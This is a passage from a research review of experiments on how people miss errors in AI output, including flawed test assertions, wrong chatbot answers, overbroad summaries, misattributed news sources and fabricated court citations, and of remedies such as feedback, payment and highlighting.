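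The hardest example involved a function that returns the values two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. The incorrect assertion compared the result with a list of shared values that kept the first list's repeats, so the correct answer failed because it didn't match [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. A programmer who trusted the incorrect assertion might try to fix a function that already worked.

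Some errors ran the other way. For a function about matching brackets, 82% recognised the incorrect assertion but only 18% accepted the correct one, so most people doubted both. The form of the assertion seems to matter, since a general habit of trusting AI output would not explain this result. In a follow-up, ten programmers worked through five functions while thinking aloud, and they tended to do well where they could compare the assertion with the description clause by clause. One saw at once that an assertion left out the description's requirement that the numbers be whole. The problem with repeated values in the shared-list example is harder to see this way, because the assertion and the description seem to cover the same points.

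Participants in the follow-up often looked for an input that would make an assertion fail, but mostly after they already suspected a problem. They used such counterexamples in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, and in 14 of those 18 they were confirming an earlier impression. When they relied at least partly on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. In the main experiment, participants who recognised an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted it. Because they had no repair to make, this gap is better evidence than the longer sessions in *Looks Fine to Me* that noticing takes time.

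The experiment was originally designed to test whether explanations in plain English would help, so some assertions came with a comment describing what they checked. On the whole, these comments made no difference to accuracy, even when they were exact. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required were worse than exact ones, and raised average confidence to 4.25, compared with 3.99 when there was no comment. These incomplete comments seem to have made people overestimate how well they understood the assertion.

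Neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted who would judge the assertions well, which seems to conflict with the advantage that advanced programmers had in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Perhaps skill helps most when people can run code and write their own tests. One of the two results may also be a fluke, given how few advanced programmers Dissanayake's team had. The assertions came from older OpenAI models and concerned single functions. Today's models would probably write fewer bad assertions, but there is no particular reason to think people would spot the remaining errors more easily.

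### Shortcuts that experienced developers use

Professional developers can't investigate everything an agent writes, and they know it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in the summer of 2025 about how they review finished work. They describe four shortcuts, each of which would fail in a different way on the billing function:

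- Reviewing the agent's plan and assuming that the code follows it. The plan might correctly state that refunds reduce the total, while the code ignores them.
- Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct. If no test includes a refund, the result is a row of passes.
- Skimming the code, the agent's summary or the names of the functions for anything odd. The flawed function is short and tidy, and nothing in it looks out of place.
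- Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory. A developer who doesn't know the programming language may not be able to tell that the subtraction is missing.

People were often open about using these shortcuts. One developer said that reviewing test results was easier than going through the code. Another, who had not known Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding that "they looked legit". A third gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if the agents agreed. This is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't help when both agents make the same mistake.

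Dhanorkar and colleagues call these "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations" to the amount of code that agents produce. This view has considerable merit, because the developers had often agreed on a plan with the agent and broken the work into small pieces, so they already had some idea of what the code should do when they skimmed it. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes, where a hidden defect would do little harm. Another said of code that others depended on, "I read every single line. I approve every single line."

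The two experiments are most relevant to the shortcut based on tests. One developer proposed going further and treating the code as a black box that nobody needs to read, provided people reviewed the tests and made sure they captured everything the product's designers wanted. Several others also said the shortcut was only as good as the tests. They were right, but reviewing tests well is difficult, as the 49% catch rate for incorrect assertions suggests.

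Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most of the group delegated fairly small tasks. The interviews show that some skilled developers take these shortcuts, but not how common the shortcuts are or how often they let a defect through. The interviews also suggest that careful review is hard to keep up because an agent asked to fix one problem may change code elsewhere, so the developer has to review everything again.

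## Experiments in which the AI's answer was wrong

In 2025 and 2026, several teams gave people questions with one right answer, along with AI answers, some or all of them wrong. In most of the experiments, people accepted wrong answers more often than they rejected them, but the figures depend a good deal on the questions and on what people stood to lose. Such questions should be easier to check than code, which is hard to review partly because it is long and can go wrong in many ways.

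### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

The Cognitive Reflection Test is a set of short puzzles in which a wrong answer tends to come to mind before the right one. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

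Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles of this type in three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants. In the first, 359 people worked on the puzzles in a university laboratory, 121 without AI and 238 with a chatbot beside each puzzle that they could question or ignore. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

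Participants consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, although a little arithmetic would probably have exposed many of the wrong answers.

| | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, advice correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, advice wrong | 31.5% |

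The 79.8% figure overstates the harm. People without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed wrong advice would have given a wrong answer anyway. The fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. It covers all the puzzles where wrong advice was available, including those where the participant never opened the chat. If the whole fall came from the puzzles where people did open it, wrong advice led to roughly 27 fewer correct answers per 100 consultations. That is still a large effect, but it is only about a third of the 79.8% figure.

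Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from "cognitive offloading", in which people hand part of a task to a tool but keep thinking about it, as they might with a calculator. Over the three experiments, people who received wrong advice followed it 73.2% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. People rejected the advice and found the right answer 19.7% of the time. The other 7.1% of the time, they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

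But the experiments recorded people's answers, not how hard they had thought, so someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would also count as having surrendered. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on AI advice, identifies this as a general weakness of the field. It separates doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and finds that nearly all studies measure reliance but few measure doubt or checking. A person may suspect an answer is wrong and use it anyway, so the share of wrong answers that people follow isn't quite the share they fail to notice.

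The confidence ratings suggest that people missed most of the errors. Participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it, and people who had received more wrong advice were not noticeably less confident. People were more likely to follow wrong advice if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test.

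### Film questions that the model got wrong

A careful person can solve the bat-and-ball puzzle without help, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) used questions that most people could answer only from memory or by guessing, such as the colour of the team's uniform in the film *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose these questions because the model in their experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Language models learn mostly from text, and the questions were about small visual details that people seldom describe in writing. Stronger models often answered correctly, though the three that the researchers tried all failed on one question. The results therefore don't indicate how often AI is wrong about films or anything else.

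In the five experiments, 3,132 participants were each given six questions and could decline to answer any of them. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, while people who could ask the AI declined 6% of the time. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. Among participants not paid for accuracy, those without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and those with it 9.2%. In the only experiment that measured confidence, the groups not paid for accuracy averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

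The fourth experiment, with 843 people, shows what people answered in place of "I don't know." Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining to answer.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| AI available, no payment | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 32% | 41% |
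| AI available, payment | 16% | 76% | 8% |

In the unpaid groups, the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 11%. It would have stayed about the same if the AI had only filled gaps in people's knowledge, so some people must have given up an answer they knew or would have guessed.

Sensible delegation could explain the drop in "I don't know" answers. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that. The payment rule made answering worthwhile for anyone who thought the answer was more likely right than wrong, and a person whose chatbot had usually been right about films could reasonably have thought so. The experiments show that people did not recognise these as questions on which an AI was likely to fail. Recognising them would have taken some knowledge of how language models learn, which most people have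 no particular reason to have.

In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared beside the question without anyone asking for it, much as search engines now put an AI summary above their results. The share of declined questions still fell, from 35% to 1% when there was no payment. The effect evidently did not require people to ask the AI, though asking might make them feel more committed to its answer.

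### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

People also accept bad answers from other people, so these results don't show that they defer to AI in particular. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether an error's supposed source matters. They asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to grade a piece of student work that already had an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given this mark, and others that an AI system had.

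Teachers could easily work out a fair mark because a list showed which of the student's five answers were right. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, worth 8 out of 10, so the suggested mark of 5 was three points too low. Others saw work with one correct answer, worth 2, so the same suggestion was three points too high.

Teachers who saw the harsh mark ended up an average of 1.38 points away from the fair one when the harsh mark was labeled as a colleague's, and 1.58 points away when it was labeled as an AI's. The raw difference is about 14%, and it rises to 22% after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, experience and other characteristics. When the mark was too generous, the average distance was 1.93 points with the colleague's label and 1.81 with the AI's, which is not a significant difference.

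The AI label made teachers correct unfairly harsh marks less, but this effect was small compared with the error they left in place with or without it. A teacher who kept the suggested 5 would have been three points off. On average, teachers removed only about half of this error, even when they believed a colleague had made it. Some may have had other reasons for their marks, and a few told the researchers they also consider circumstances such as illness. Nobody graded the work without a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from seeing one.

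It is unclear why only harsh marks benefited from the AI label. Goulas and colleagues propose that teachers thought a strict AI more competent, and attribute over half of the effect to this. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations, which fits poorly with that explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after grading, so they may partly have been justifying what they had just done. The label's effect seemed larger among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. These comparisons are quite uncertain, but they don't support the idea that familiarity with technology makes people better at catching an AI's mistakes.

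### When the checker also has an AI assistant

One proposed remedy for poor checking is to give people an AI assistant. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried this with 3,957 questions from eight datasets, on topics from everyday customs around the world to whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Their 416 raters made 35,613 judgements, some working without help and others with one of two kinds of assistance. Three people answered each question in each condition, and the researchers used the most common answer.

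In one condition, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet supplied up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence in them to discourage people from simply picking its top answer. They also separately recorded Sonnet's own answer to each question, which was correct about 65% of the time.

| Correct answers per 100 questions | People alone | People with Sonnet's suggestions |
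|---|---|---|
| On the 65 that Sonnet answered correctly | 50 | 55 |
| On the 35 that Sonnet got wrong | 13 | 7 |
| All questions | 63 | 62 |

People who saw Sonnet's suggestions did better on the questions it got right and worse on those it got wrong, so overall accuracy was nearly the same with suggestions (61.7%) as without (62.5%). On the 35 questions Sonnet got wrong, accuracy was 20.6% with suggestions and 36.7% without. If the person is there to correct the AI, these 35 questions are the ones that matter, and people with suggestions got about half as many of them right as people without.

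The second kind of assistance used Google's Gemini to break each question into smaller steps, so that people could supply information where the model's confidence was low. On questions that Gemini got wrong, people were again less accurate with help (21.8%) than without it (36.2%), although their overall accuracy was slightly higher with help, at 64.5%. On CulturalBench, the dataset about customs, the assistant had already filled in 96% of the steps, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

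Shi and colleagues do not claim that the assistance caused these differences. They collected the conditions in separate studies, and it is not clear from their records that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The figures also cover questions that the model got wrong when it answered alone, and people sometimes saw suggestions that differed from that answer. Still, the assistance seems likely to have been at least part of the cause, because the differences are large, appear with both kinds of assistance, and agree with Shaw and Nave's randomised results.

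On FACTS, a set of 300 questions that mostly require a web search, accuracy was 26.3 percentage points lower with Sonnet's suggestions than without. On CulturalBench, the other factual dataset, it hardly differed. The models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they assisted people, so the suggestions on FACTS were probably often wrong. People without assistance may have looked up the answers themselves, but the researchers don't know how many did. Accuracy on FACTS may therefore have been lower partly because people with suggestions chose from a plausible list when they would otherwise have searched.

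People working alone were less accurate overall than either Sonnet or Gemini, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. Gemini and Sonnet tended to fail on the same questions, and people's mistakes overlapped less with the models'. A company that replaced its human reviewers with a second model could end up with more uncorrected errors, even if that model was more accurate than the reviewers.

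### Payment, feedback and the case for the other side

Payment and feedback helped people reject wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of wrong advice, compared with 20.0% among the others. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling correct advice from wrong rather than just more suspicious.

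People given payment and feedback may also have tried harder at the puzzles. On a puzzle without the chatbot, their accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 42.4% for the others. When the chatbot was available but wrong, their accuracy was 45.5%, almost 19 points lower than without it. Payment and feedback therefore reduced the damage from wrong advice but didn't remove it. The experiment introduced both at once, so it can't show which helped.

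Marcoccia and colleagues found that payment without feedback made a modest difference. In their fourth experiment, payment reduced the average number of questions on which people requested advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and raised their share of correct answers from 11% to 16%. Payment did not improve accuracy among people without AI there, so most of the gain probably came from relying on the AI less. Answering was still not worthwhile, because under the payment rule people with AI would have lost about 6 cents per question on average and people without it about half a cent.

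In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit barely changed how often people followed the chatbot's wrong advice (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without it), although it reduced accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. People may have accepted most answers so readily that having more time made little difference. Relying on the chatbot can also be more useful under time pressure. When its advice was correct, frequent users got 71.3% of puzzles right under the limit, compared with 46.9% for people who had neither the chatbot nor a time limit.

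People also become more careful when they find out that the AI has been wrong. In an experiment with 577 people, Anthis and colleagues (2026) found that participants relied less on the AI after seeing more errors. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* likewise fixed more silent defects after learning how their earlier solutions had performed. But people can become more careful in response to an error only if they know about it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, nobody told participants which answers had been wrong, which may be why more wrong advice did not noticeably lower their confidence.

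A standing notice that AI can make mistakes is easier to provide than feedback, but a review by Blanchard and colleagues found only weak and mixed evidence that such notices work. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, though few studies tested them. This makes sense, since a general notice gives people no reason to doubt one answer more than another. In one experiment in the review, explanations without sources made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

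*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of showing people arguments for both possible answers to a question. In the first study, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave an initial answer, questioned GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also read an argument by the model for each answer before the conversation.

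Reading both arguments made people follow the model less. Someone who began at even odds would, on average, end up about 74% sure of the model's answer after reading the arguments, compared with about 83% without them. When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate, but the researchers had not originally planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence. Overall, the arguments brought no significant improvement, and readers' final probability estimates were somewhat less accurate by a standard measure. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus also had no effect, but the reward was rather distant because it depended on whether an AI could improve by imitating their questions.

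Each participant faced one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong. Of the 192 participants, 72 (38%) answered it correctly, which is worse than guessing between the two answers. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or did both. One strategy was to ask the model about each possible answer separately and check whether its replies were consistent.

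In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. A person checking an answer may search for it directly and find pages that seem to agree.

### When most answers are right

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and in Marcoccia's, nearly all of the AI's answers were. This gives researchers enough errors to study, but most people would soon stop using an AI that was wrong so often. The next table takes the rates of accuracy and of following the chatbot from Shaw and Nave's first experiment and applies them to more reliable chatbots, assuming people would behave the same way.

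| Share of the chatbot's answers that are correct | Average accuracy with the chatbot available | Wrong answers followed per 100 consultations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 40 |
| 75% | 61% | 20 |
| 95% | 69% | 4 |

People without the chatbot got 46% right, so having it helped on average even when half of its answers were wrong and people rarely noticed the mistakes. By the same arithmetic, it would have lowered their average accuracy only if fewer than about 36% of its answers were correct.

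Scrutiny can also lower accuracy. The model in Recchia's first study was right on 75% of the questions, while people who had questioned it were right on 71%. Someone who accepted every answer would have done slightly better than the average participant, because people rejected some correct answers along with the wrong ones. In real life, though, a few wrong answers can matter more than many right ones. A person checking a drug dose may reasonably accept a lot of wasted effort to avoid one bad mistake.

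These projections assume that people would treat a better AI the same way, which might not be true. If people rely less on an AI after they see it fail, they will presumably rely more on one that seldom fails. The catch rate could then be lower in everyday use than in the experiments, even as the number of errors falls. Automation research from the 1990s is consistent with this, since the students in Skitka's simulator missed many events that their usually reliable aid did not announce. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

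Other differences could make everyday users more careful. They choose their own questions, often know something about the subject, can search elsewhere, and may have more at stake than a few cents. A participant who earns a small fixed fee has little reason to spend five minutes checking the colour of a turtle in a cartoon. The experiments are therefore probably a better guide to how people treat answers they care little about than to how they would treat a diagnosis.

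Whether users can notice an error also depends on the kind of error. Current models would seldom get the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong, and the mistakes they still make tend to be on harder or more obscure questions, where users are also less likely to know better. Users can check a chatbot's answer to a simple sum themselves, but they may have only the chatbot's explanation to compare with its answer about evidence law.

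A reliable model does not guarantee a good result. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used AI models to work out what was wrong with a patient and what to do next. The models did well alone, but people who used them identified relevant conditions less often than the models alone and did no better than people who used their ordinary sources. Errors can arise in the conversation, for instance when a user leaves out a symptom or misunderstands the advice. Experiments that give everyone the same short question and a single clear answer leave out most of these errors.

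## Summaries and citations passed on without reading the source

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer to a short puzzle can solve the puzzle themselves in a minute or two. A summary takes longer to check, because the evidence is in the document that the reader hoped to avoid reading.

Omissions, such as the clause 19 exit penalty missing from the tenant's summary, are especially hard to notice. A letting agent might suspect that something was missing, because leases usually cover early exit. But people often ask for summaries of things they know little about, so they may not know what should be there.

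Users seem to do better when they have something to compare AI output with. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Yale School of Medicine study in which AI-drafted clinical notes often left out important details, such as how long the symptoms had lasted. First-year medical students who used these drafts to revise their own notes generally maintained the notes' quality. The students could compare the drafts with what they had written, but someone who asks for a summary instead of reading the source has no notes to check it against.

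### Conclusions broader than the source

A summary can also keep a finding but drop the words that limit it. In one drug trial, young people with type 2 diabetes who took a weekly dose of dulaglutide had better blood sugar control over 26 weeks than those who took a placebo. In its summary, the AI model LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the dose, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and added a claim about safety, which the original conclusion had not mentioned.

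Peters and Chin-Yee give this example in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), which compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original abstracts and articles. They classed a conclusion as broad if it made a claim about a whole category without giving a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 had a broad conclusion. Broad conclusions were much more common in the summaries, as these results for four of the models show.

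| Model | Broad conclusions per 100 summaries, plain request | Same, when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

A careful user might tell the model not to introduce inaccuracies, but this instruction made three of these four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether mentioning inaccuracy makes it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. Making the output less random reduced the problem, though ordinary chatbot users often can't change that setting.

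They also compared AI summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries experts wrote for the digest NEJM Journal Watch. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. The experts were writing for other experts, so the gap might have been smaller with summaries from a university press office.

These figures probably overstate how often a reader would be misled, because the method classifies wording and does not judge whether the broader claim is true. In one example, an abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" less cancer among adults with obesity, and the summary had "is associated with". Few patients would act differently because of that change. The dulaglutide summary is a more serious case, but the method counts the two equally.

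### News answers with the wrong source

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study of AI answers about the news by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to the EBU's press release, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or incorrect attributions), and 20% had major accuracy problems.

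Gemini accounts for much of the 45%. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of the other assistants. In the full report, the EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the others. A user of another assistant would therefore have encountered fewer faults than the 45% suggests.

Readers can see when a source is missing, but if an assistant attributes a claim to the BBC that the BBC never made, the answer looks as well supported as a correct one, and perhaps better. The study measures how many such faults there were, but the raters were professional journalists looking for them, so it doesn't show how many an ordinary reader would have caught.

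The assistants improved during 2025. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier BBC test to 37% in the later study. The 37% figure is lower than the overall 45%, presumably because it covers only the BBC's part of the work.

### What newer models have changed

Current models invent less than earlier ones, but they still overstate what their sources support. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) had seven AI systems search for documents and write long reports with citations. The paper defines "smoothing" as drawing a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the cited evidence as a whole allows.

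Their method first extracts a report's main conclusions. For each one, an AI model searches all the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another looks for anything that limits or contradicts it. After grouping the evidence by topic, a third model scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially stronger than its sources. The table gives the range over four sets of questions for the five commercial systems.

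| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

On every set of questions, less than 2% of the conclusions from each of these systems got the worst score, which includes pure invention. But even the best systems overstated about a quarter of their conclusions. The scores come from AI models, one of which was used to find objections, so a human reader might be more lenient. Claude models stayed closest to the source in Peters and Chin-Yee's test, but OpenAI's models did better here. The tests measured different things, but a user who chose a model based on the 2025 results might want to reconsider.

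Smoothing is especially hard to catch by following a link. One AI-written report concluded that one image-generation method was more promising than a rival. In a paper it cited, people preferred the favoured method's pictures, but a table showed that the method scored lower on a standard test. A reader who opened the paper to confirm the claim could find support for it and stop there.

The systems don't always read their sources either. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. Singha Roy and colleagues think limited reading contributes to smoothing and working through the full documents can reduce it. Yet Luna overstated less than most of the other systems, so differences in reading can't be the whole explanation.

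AI models do better when someone asks them specific questions about one document. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested four models on 24 research papers about a virus that may cause breast cancer. The models filled in a long questionnaire about each paper, and experts answered the parts that needed specialist knowledge. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. The models rarely invented content, but they were weaker at judging a study's methods and at spotting contradictions within a paper.

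A questionnaire leaves less room for omissions because someone has already decided what matters. The tenant would probably have learned about clause 19 by asking what it costs to leave early. But to think of that question, the tenant would need to know something about leases, or at least think ahead to the spring.

Some evidence suggests that newer models also favor broad wording. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), ChatGPT-5 preferred unqualified general statements for reporting science, while people clearly did not. AI models also rated scientific conclusions more highly than laypeople or scientists did. A model asked to review its own summary may therefore fail to flag a missing qualifier.

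### Checking with the article, with passages or with an explanation

Many AI products now show evidence next to an answer to make checking quicker. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three forms of this evidence. They gave 162 people in the United States tables of facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each table had five entries, such as the study's location and main finding, and about 30% of all entries were wrong. For a study of grouse in Scotland, for example, the false location was Alberta, Canada.

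Participants marked each entry as correct or incorrect. A third of them could open the full article as a PDF and search it. Another third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the entry. The rest saw an explanation written by an AI model.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Entries judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
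| Entries accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Catch rate for wrong entries | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The catch rates are calculated from the two rows above them, assuming exactly 30% of the entries were wrong. Both tools saved time, and the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. But people with AI explanations caught far fewer of the wrong entries. Their overall accuracy held up because they accepted about 98% of the correct ones, compared with 91% for people with the full article. A company that measured only speed and overall accuracy could easily pick the explanations.

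All three groups were almost equally confident in their judgements, at 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5. People who read explanations rated them no more trustworthy than the other groups rated the paragraphs or the article. But they trusted the AI that had produced the entries more than the other groups did, perhaps because they had found so few mistakes in its work.

The study's design put the explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each entry and explain whether it was correct, but they instructed that model to justify the entry, right or wrong. The model sometimes explained why an entry was wrong anyway, but it must often have defended false entries. It was also a small model on a low reasoning setting. A strong model instructed to look for errors would probably have done less harm. The result still applies to products that ask a model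 to explain its answer without asking whether the answer is right.

The harm was mostly in more complicated entries, such as lists and summaries, where people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. People with paragraphs fell in between, though they tended to reject too much rather than accept too much. For a single fact, such as a location, accuracy was similar with all three forms of evidence.

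Paragraphs therefore seem a sensible compromise for checking stated facts. They may be less useful for finding omissions, because the search used the words of the AI's answer. A search based on the tenant's summary would find the clauses on rent, the deposit and repairs, but could easily miss clause 19. Irons and colleagues mention earlier research in which people working from retrieved passages were faster but more likely to miss key information.

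Their participants were also more diligent than many real users. The researchers excluded responses where people had hardly opened the evidence, so the catch rates describe people who looked at it. But the participants were not professionals with a stake in the data, who might look harder.

### Highlighting likely errors and omissions

An earlier experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tried to direct readers' attention to the faults. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) describes how 140 Accenture research professionals wrote two executive summaries from ChatGPT output. One group saw correct text, possible errors and omissions highlighted, another saw only the errors and omissions highlighted, and a third saw no highlighting.

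Full highlighting helped people find errors and omissions but made them slower. Marking only errors and omissions seemed to give the best balance of accuracy and speed. This is one of the few remedies aimed directly at omissions, since a mark can show where something is missing. But the highlighting tool was hypothetical. A working version would have to identify the missing material, and if it could do that reliably, it could presumably add the material to the summary.

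Afterwards, the three groups agreed equally that they were more aware of the types of errors to look for. Chakraborty, Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, interprets this as evidence that people continued to overestimate their ability to find errors. It is weak evidence, because a question about awareness doesn't measure ability. The answers do suggest that the highlighting worked by pointing people to particular passages rather than by making them feel better informed. Chakraborty's article is a sponsored commentary and gives no figures for the improvement.

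### Court citations that nobody looked up

Checking whether a court case exists is much easier than checking a summary. A lawyer can type the case's name into a legal database and find out within minutes, without judging what matters. Lawyers also have a professional duty not to mislead the court. Even so, they and others regularly submit documents that cite cases an AI has made up.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a list called *AI Hallucination Cases* of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. The list grew by about five entries a day between those dates. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis in which 60% of the American cases involved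 people representing themselves, who may lack access to a good legal database or may not know that an AI can invent a case.

Apart from a few unconfirmed cases, the list includes only those in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It can't show what share of fabricated citations people catch, or how many lawyers use AI and check every citation, which may well be most of them. Part of the list's growth may also come from courts looking harder.

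In one English case, false citations got past several people. Romania wanted to extradite a woman who had sold fireworks without a licence and a man convicted of several other offences. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) argued the case for Romania. Much depended on whether courts should still follow a 2008 ruling that they look at the total sentence rather than the sentence for each offence. In a document dated 3 June 2025, the CPS supported its position with two cases that do not exist, *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*.

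According to the judgment, *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (Sweeting, 2026), the CPS lawyer who reviewed the document did not properly check it. Nine days later, a junior barrister repeated the citations in a second document. In September, a judge gave permission for the appeal with these documents before the court, and nobody raised the problem. The appellants' lawyers searched the usual databases, found nothing, and told the CPS on 3 February 2026, a week before the hearing.

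The CPS later said that the citations had probably come from AI, but it blamed the failure to check them. Managers reviewed 78 other cases by the same lawyer, found no similar errors, and considered the lawyer's work to be of a good standard, so the lapse seems to have been unusual. It did not affect the result because the problem was discovered before the hearing.

For three months, the CPS wrongly said that its barristers had not noticed the error until the appellants pointed it out. The junior barrister had also been unable to find the cases and had told the CPS shortly before the appellants did. The barristers had left both cases out of their written argument of 2 February without explaining why, and the court at first assumed they had not noticed the problem.

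The appellants' lawyers had a strong reason to look up the cases, since a false citation would weaken their opponent. Most people who receive a summary at work have no such incentive to check it. Axios mentions a March 2026 paper that found service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

Judges can also pass on false citations, even though they are supposed to catch errors that the parties miss. The law firm Dechert describes two examples in *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). In Mississippi, a law clerk used AI to draft a federal court order that cited a nonexistent decision and attributed statements to fictitious people. An appeals court overturned a later ruling in the lawsuit and removed the judge from the case in October 2026. In Oklahoma, a state judge admitted that an order he had drafted with research from ChatGPT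 cited two nonexistent cases.

People may not realise that they are using AI output. UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court* (2026), drawing on reporting by The Guardian, describes another CPS case, in which a senior prosecutor discussed an imaginary ruling in detail. The ruling probably came from an AI summary in internet search results.

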